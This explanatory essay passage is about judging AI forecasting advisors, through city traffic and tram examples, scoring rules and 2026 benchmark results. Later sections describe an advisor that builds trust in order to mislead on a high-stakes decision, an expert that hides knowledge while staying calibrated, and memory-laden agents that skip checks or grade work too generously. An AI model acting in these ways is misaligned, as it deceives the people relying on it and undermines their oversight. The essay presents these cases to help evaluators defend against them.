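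Advisors can also gain by gambling on linked questions. Suppose there is an even chance of a rail strike in June. If it happens, each of 100 claims about crowded buses has a 90% chance of coming true, and otherwise a 10% chance. An honest advisor says 50% every time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. An advisor that bets on the strike says 90% every time and averages 0.09 if the strike happens and 0.73 if it doesn't. Its expected score is worse, but it has an even chance of beating the honest advisor easily. If several advisors gamble in different directions, one of them will probably come first. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with forecasts that depend on a presidential election, and recommend comparing forecasters over several separate periods so that no single event decides the ranking.

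### Calibration without knowledge

An advisor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% come true. A calibrated advisor can still be useless, though people often treat calibration as the main test of a forecaster. The three invented advisors below forecast the same 100 claims, of which 60 come true.

| Forecasts | Claims that came true | Calibration penalty | Sorting penalty | Brier score |
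| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% for all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% for 50 claims, 30% for the others | 45 and 15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 70% for those same 50 claims, 50% for the others | 45 and 15 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The advisor that always states the base rate of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the city tell good plans from bad ones. The last advisor is badly calibrated but much more useful.

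The two penalties add up to the Brier score. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often claims given that probability came true. The sorting penalty, which statisticians call the refinement score, measures how mixed the outcomes are among claims given the same probability. Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that only the sorting shows expertise, since anyone with the record can correct the stated probabilities. They prove that replacing each forecast with how often earlier forecasts at the same value came true removes essentially the whole calibration penalty in the long run. In the example, the city would learn to read the last advisor's "70%" as 90%.

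An advisor can be calibrated without even knowing the base rate. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, as long as the forecaster picks forecasts partly at random.

A simple version of the method needs only a tally of how often it has rained after each forecast. It can't have rained less often than forecast after forecasts of 0%, or more often than forecast after forecasts of 100%. So there must be two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 41%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. The forecaster tosses a weighted coin to choose between them. Rain would make the tally worse for 40% but better for 41%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right weights, these effects nearly cancel on average, so the errors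 stay small compared with the number of forecasts as that number grows.

An advisor that does know the answers can hide them and still be calibrated. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study an expert who gains from certain decisions and has to pass a calibration test. They prove that the expert can do as well as the prosecutor who chose what investigation to run. Take the 100 signal plans again. Thirty would help the buses, and the city approves any plan with at least a 50% chance of helping. An advisor that knows which ones help can state 50% for those 30 and for 30 useless ones, and 0% for the rest. Half of the plans given 50% help, so the advisor is perfectly calibrated, and the city approves all 60.

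The Brier score would be 0.15 instead of the perfect score an honest advisor could have earned. But the city can't tell from 0.15 alone whether the advisor withheld something or the plans were hard to predict. It needs to compare the advisor with a second one that has similar knowledge. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcome, and uses the forecaster's decision to accept or reject it as evidence of knowledge.

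### Judging forecasters only after disasters

People tend to look up old forecasts when something has gone badly wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if they evaluate forecasts only then, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Someone who had forecast a tornado every time in 1884 would have predicted all 51, compared with Finley's 28. Anyone who studied only the tornadoes would have missed the 2,752 false alarms.

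A proper scoring rule doesn't help if the city applies it to the wrong days. Suppose snow brings a 10% chance of gridlock, and it snows on 100 days.

| Forecast on every snowy day | Average Brier score on the 10 days with gridlock | On all 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (honest) | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.73 |

An inquiry that looked only at the ten bad days would praise the alarmist and blame the honest advisor. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that sorting forecasts by outcome makes even a calibrated forecaster seem to have underestimated extreme events.

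Researchers still make this mistake. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) lists recent comparisons of weather models that look only at forecasts for extremes that occurred. The city can still focus on dangerous situations if it selects days using information it had beforehand, such as a forecast of snow, and then scores all of those days.

### AI forecasters against people in 2026

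Metaculus provides the cleanest comparison, because its bots and Pros answer the same questions in the same weeks. To form the bot team, Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. It then combines their forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the figures for six seasons.

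| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
| --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. The Pros' lead in the last two seasons could easily be due to chance. Individual bots have also caught up. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, but in summer only four did. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents.

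ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from databases of things like share prices and conflict deaths, and half from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above them on the market questions.

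However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems mostly answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench is comparing improving machines with a two-year-old measure of human performance. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results don't have this problem and support the same conclusion, so the best AI systems have probably caught up with the best people on questions like these.

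A forecaster can catch up with people and still add little. On ForecastBench's market questions, systems can see the betting price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than copying that price would have. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50, copying the price scored 70.9, the superforecasters 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. ForecastBench's own simple bots scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

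A city can calculate the score an advisor would have earned by just repeating the information it was given. If the traffic office gives the advisor its own forecast for June and the advisor returns the same number, the advisor will have a respectable record even though it added nothing to the forecast.

The city also has to compare scores from the same date, because ForecastBench's index depends on how hard all its questions so far have been. The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts and their margin over the market price had not changed.

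### Records built on past questions

A developer that doesn't want to wait for results can run a backtest, in which the model forecasts past events as if they hadn't happened yet. The developer might then show the city an impressive record on last year's signal projects elsewhere. But Paleka and colleagues found several ways the answers can leak into such a test.

- The question can give away its own answer. If someone in 2025 uses "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" as a test question, the answer must already be known, and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had a flaw of this kind.
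- A search engine can return later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 brought up US politics, although the date became politically famous only in 2021.
- The model may know about events after its official cutoff date. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a presidential meeting that November once a prompt told it that its cutoff was later. It might have guessed the date from earlier reports.
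- The model may have read human forecasts of the same event, so it can match people by copying them.

Paleka and colleagues have shown that these leaks could have raised published results, but not that they did. Telling the model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem, because models can't reliably date their knowledge, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).

The city can ask for results only on projects that finished after the developer released the model, from tests run without live web search. It should also discard any question if one of the possible answers could not yet have been confirmed. That will probably leave few projects, and the city should treat the results as a reason to begin a trial, not as a substitute for one.

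### From good forecasts to trusted recommendations

Even an excellent forecasting record is only partial evidence that an advisor's recommendations are good. The Metaculus questions resolved within a few months and were mostly about public events, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. An advisor can predict such things well without knowing what would happen if a city changed its traffic signals. Records of conditional forecasts are better evidence, especially when the forecasts are tested in trials where the city randomly chose which junctions to change.

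A track record is also less useful when an advisor moves to a new field. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with Brier scores, for example, was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of questions. In the spring tournament, the bots beat the Pros on questions with numerical answers but lost on multiple-choice ones, although both samples were small. So the city should keep a separate tally for each field, and when an advisor starts in a new field, the city should first use it for decisions that are easy to reverse.

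After an update, the old record describes a system that the city no longer uses. Newer models are usually better, but not always. Metaculus's bot with GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points in spring, while its bot with GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3, though that difference could be due to chance. Before switching, the city can put its open questions to both versions and compare their scores as the questions resolve. It can't use questions that have already resolved, because the new version may have learned the outcomes in training. With 31 questions, the city would probably notice a disastrous update that worsened the average score by 0.10, but not a slight decline.

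An advisor's behaviour can change without an update if it keeps notes between sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models with and without such notes. When users had asked an agent to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, it later skipped confirmation and checks in simulated high-stakes tasks. Agents with memories of giving emotional support judged mathematical work too generously. A long run of pleasant, minor work can therefore make an advisor less reliable on a major question. The city can put important questions to the advisor twice, with and without its memory, and investigate any difference.

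An advisor might also build a good record in order to exploit it later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, showed that someone with uncertain motives can become credible by providing accurate information, and described when that reputation is worth exploiting. *The Confidence Game* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that earn a reward whenever a user delegates a task to them. These agents have to weigh immediate reward against future reputation.

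Suppose the advisor's developer earns a fee of 1 each month and has a 95% chance each month of keeping the contract. Honest advice is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in expected fees. If the city would certainly detect misleading advice and end the contract, misleading it pays only when the gain exceeds 20 months' fees. If the city would detect it only half the time, a gain of 10.5 months' fees is enough. Misleading the city about routine signal timings would never gain the developer that much, but misleading it about a contract for a new tram line might.

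The city can't identify such an advisor by asking minor questions, however many it asks. Suppose 10% of advisors would mislead the city about the tram line, but their advice on small matters is as good as everyone else's. After 784 good forecasts about buses, the chance that this advisor would mislead the city about the tram line is still 10%. The record is strong evidence of competence, but no evidence of how the advisor behaves when the stakes are high.

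Current results don't show that AI advisors plan such a betrayal, but the city can protect itself without settling that question. It can increase the size of decisions gradually, so that no single one is worth more to the developer than the rest of the contract. It can also hold back part of the fee until the result is known, and pay for audits to improve its chance of detecting bad advice. For the tram line, it should also get advice from another developer's system, which has no share in the gain, and have engineers check the calculations as carefully as if the advisor had no record.
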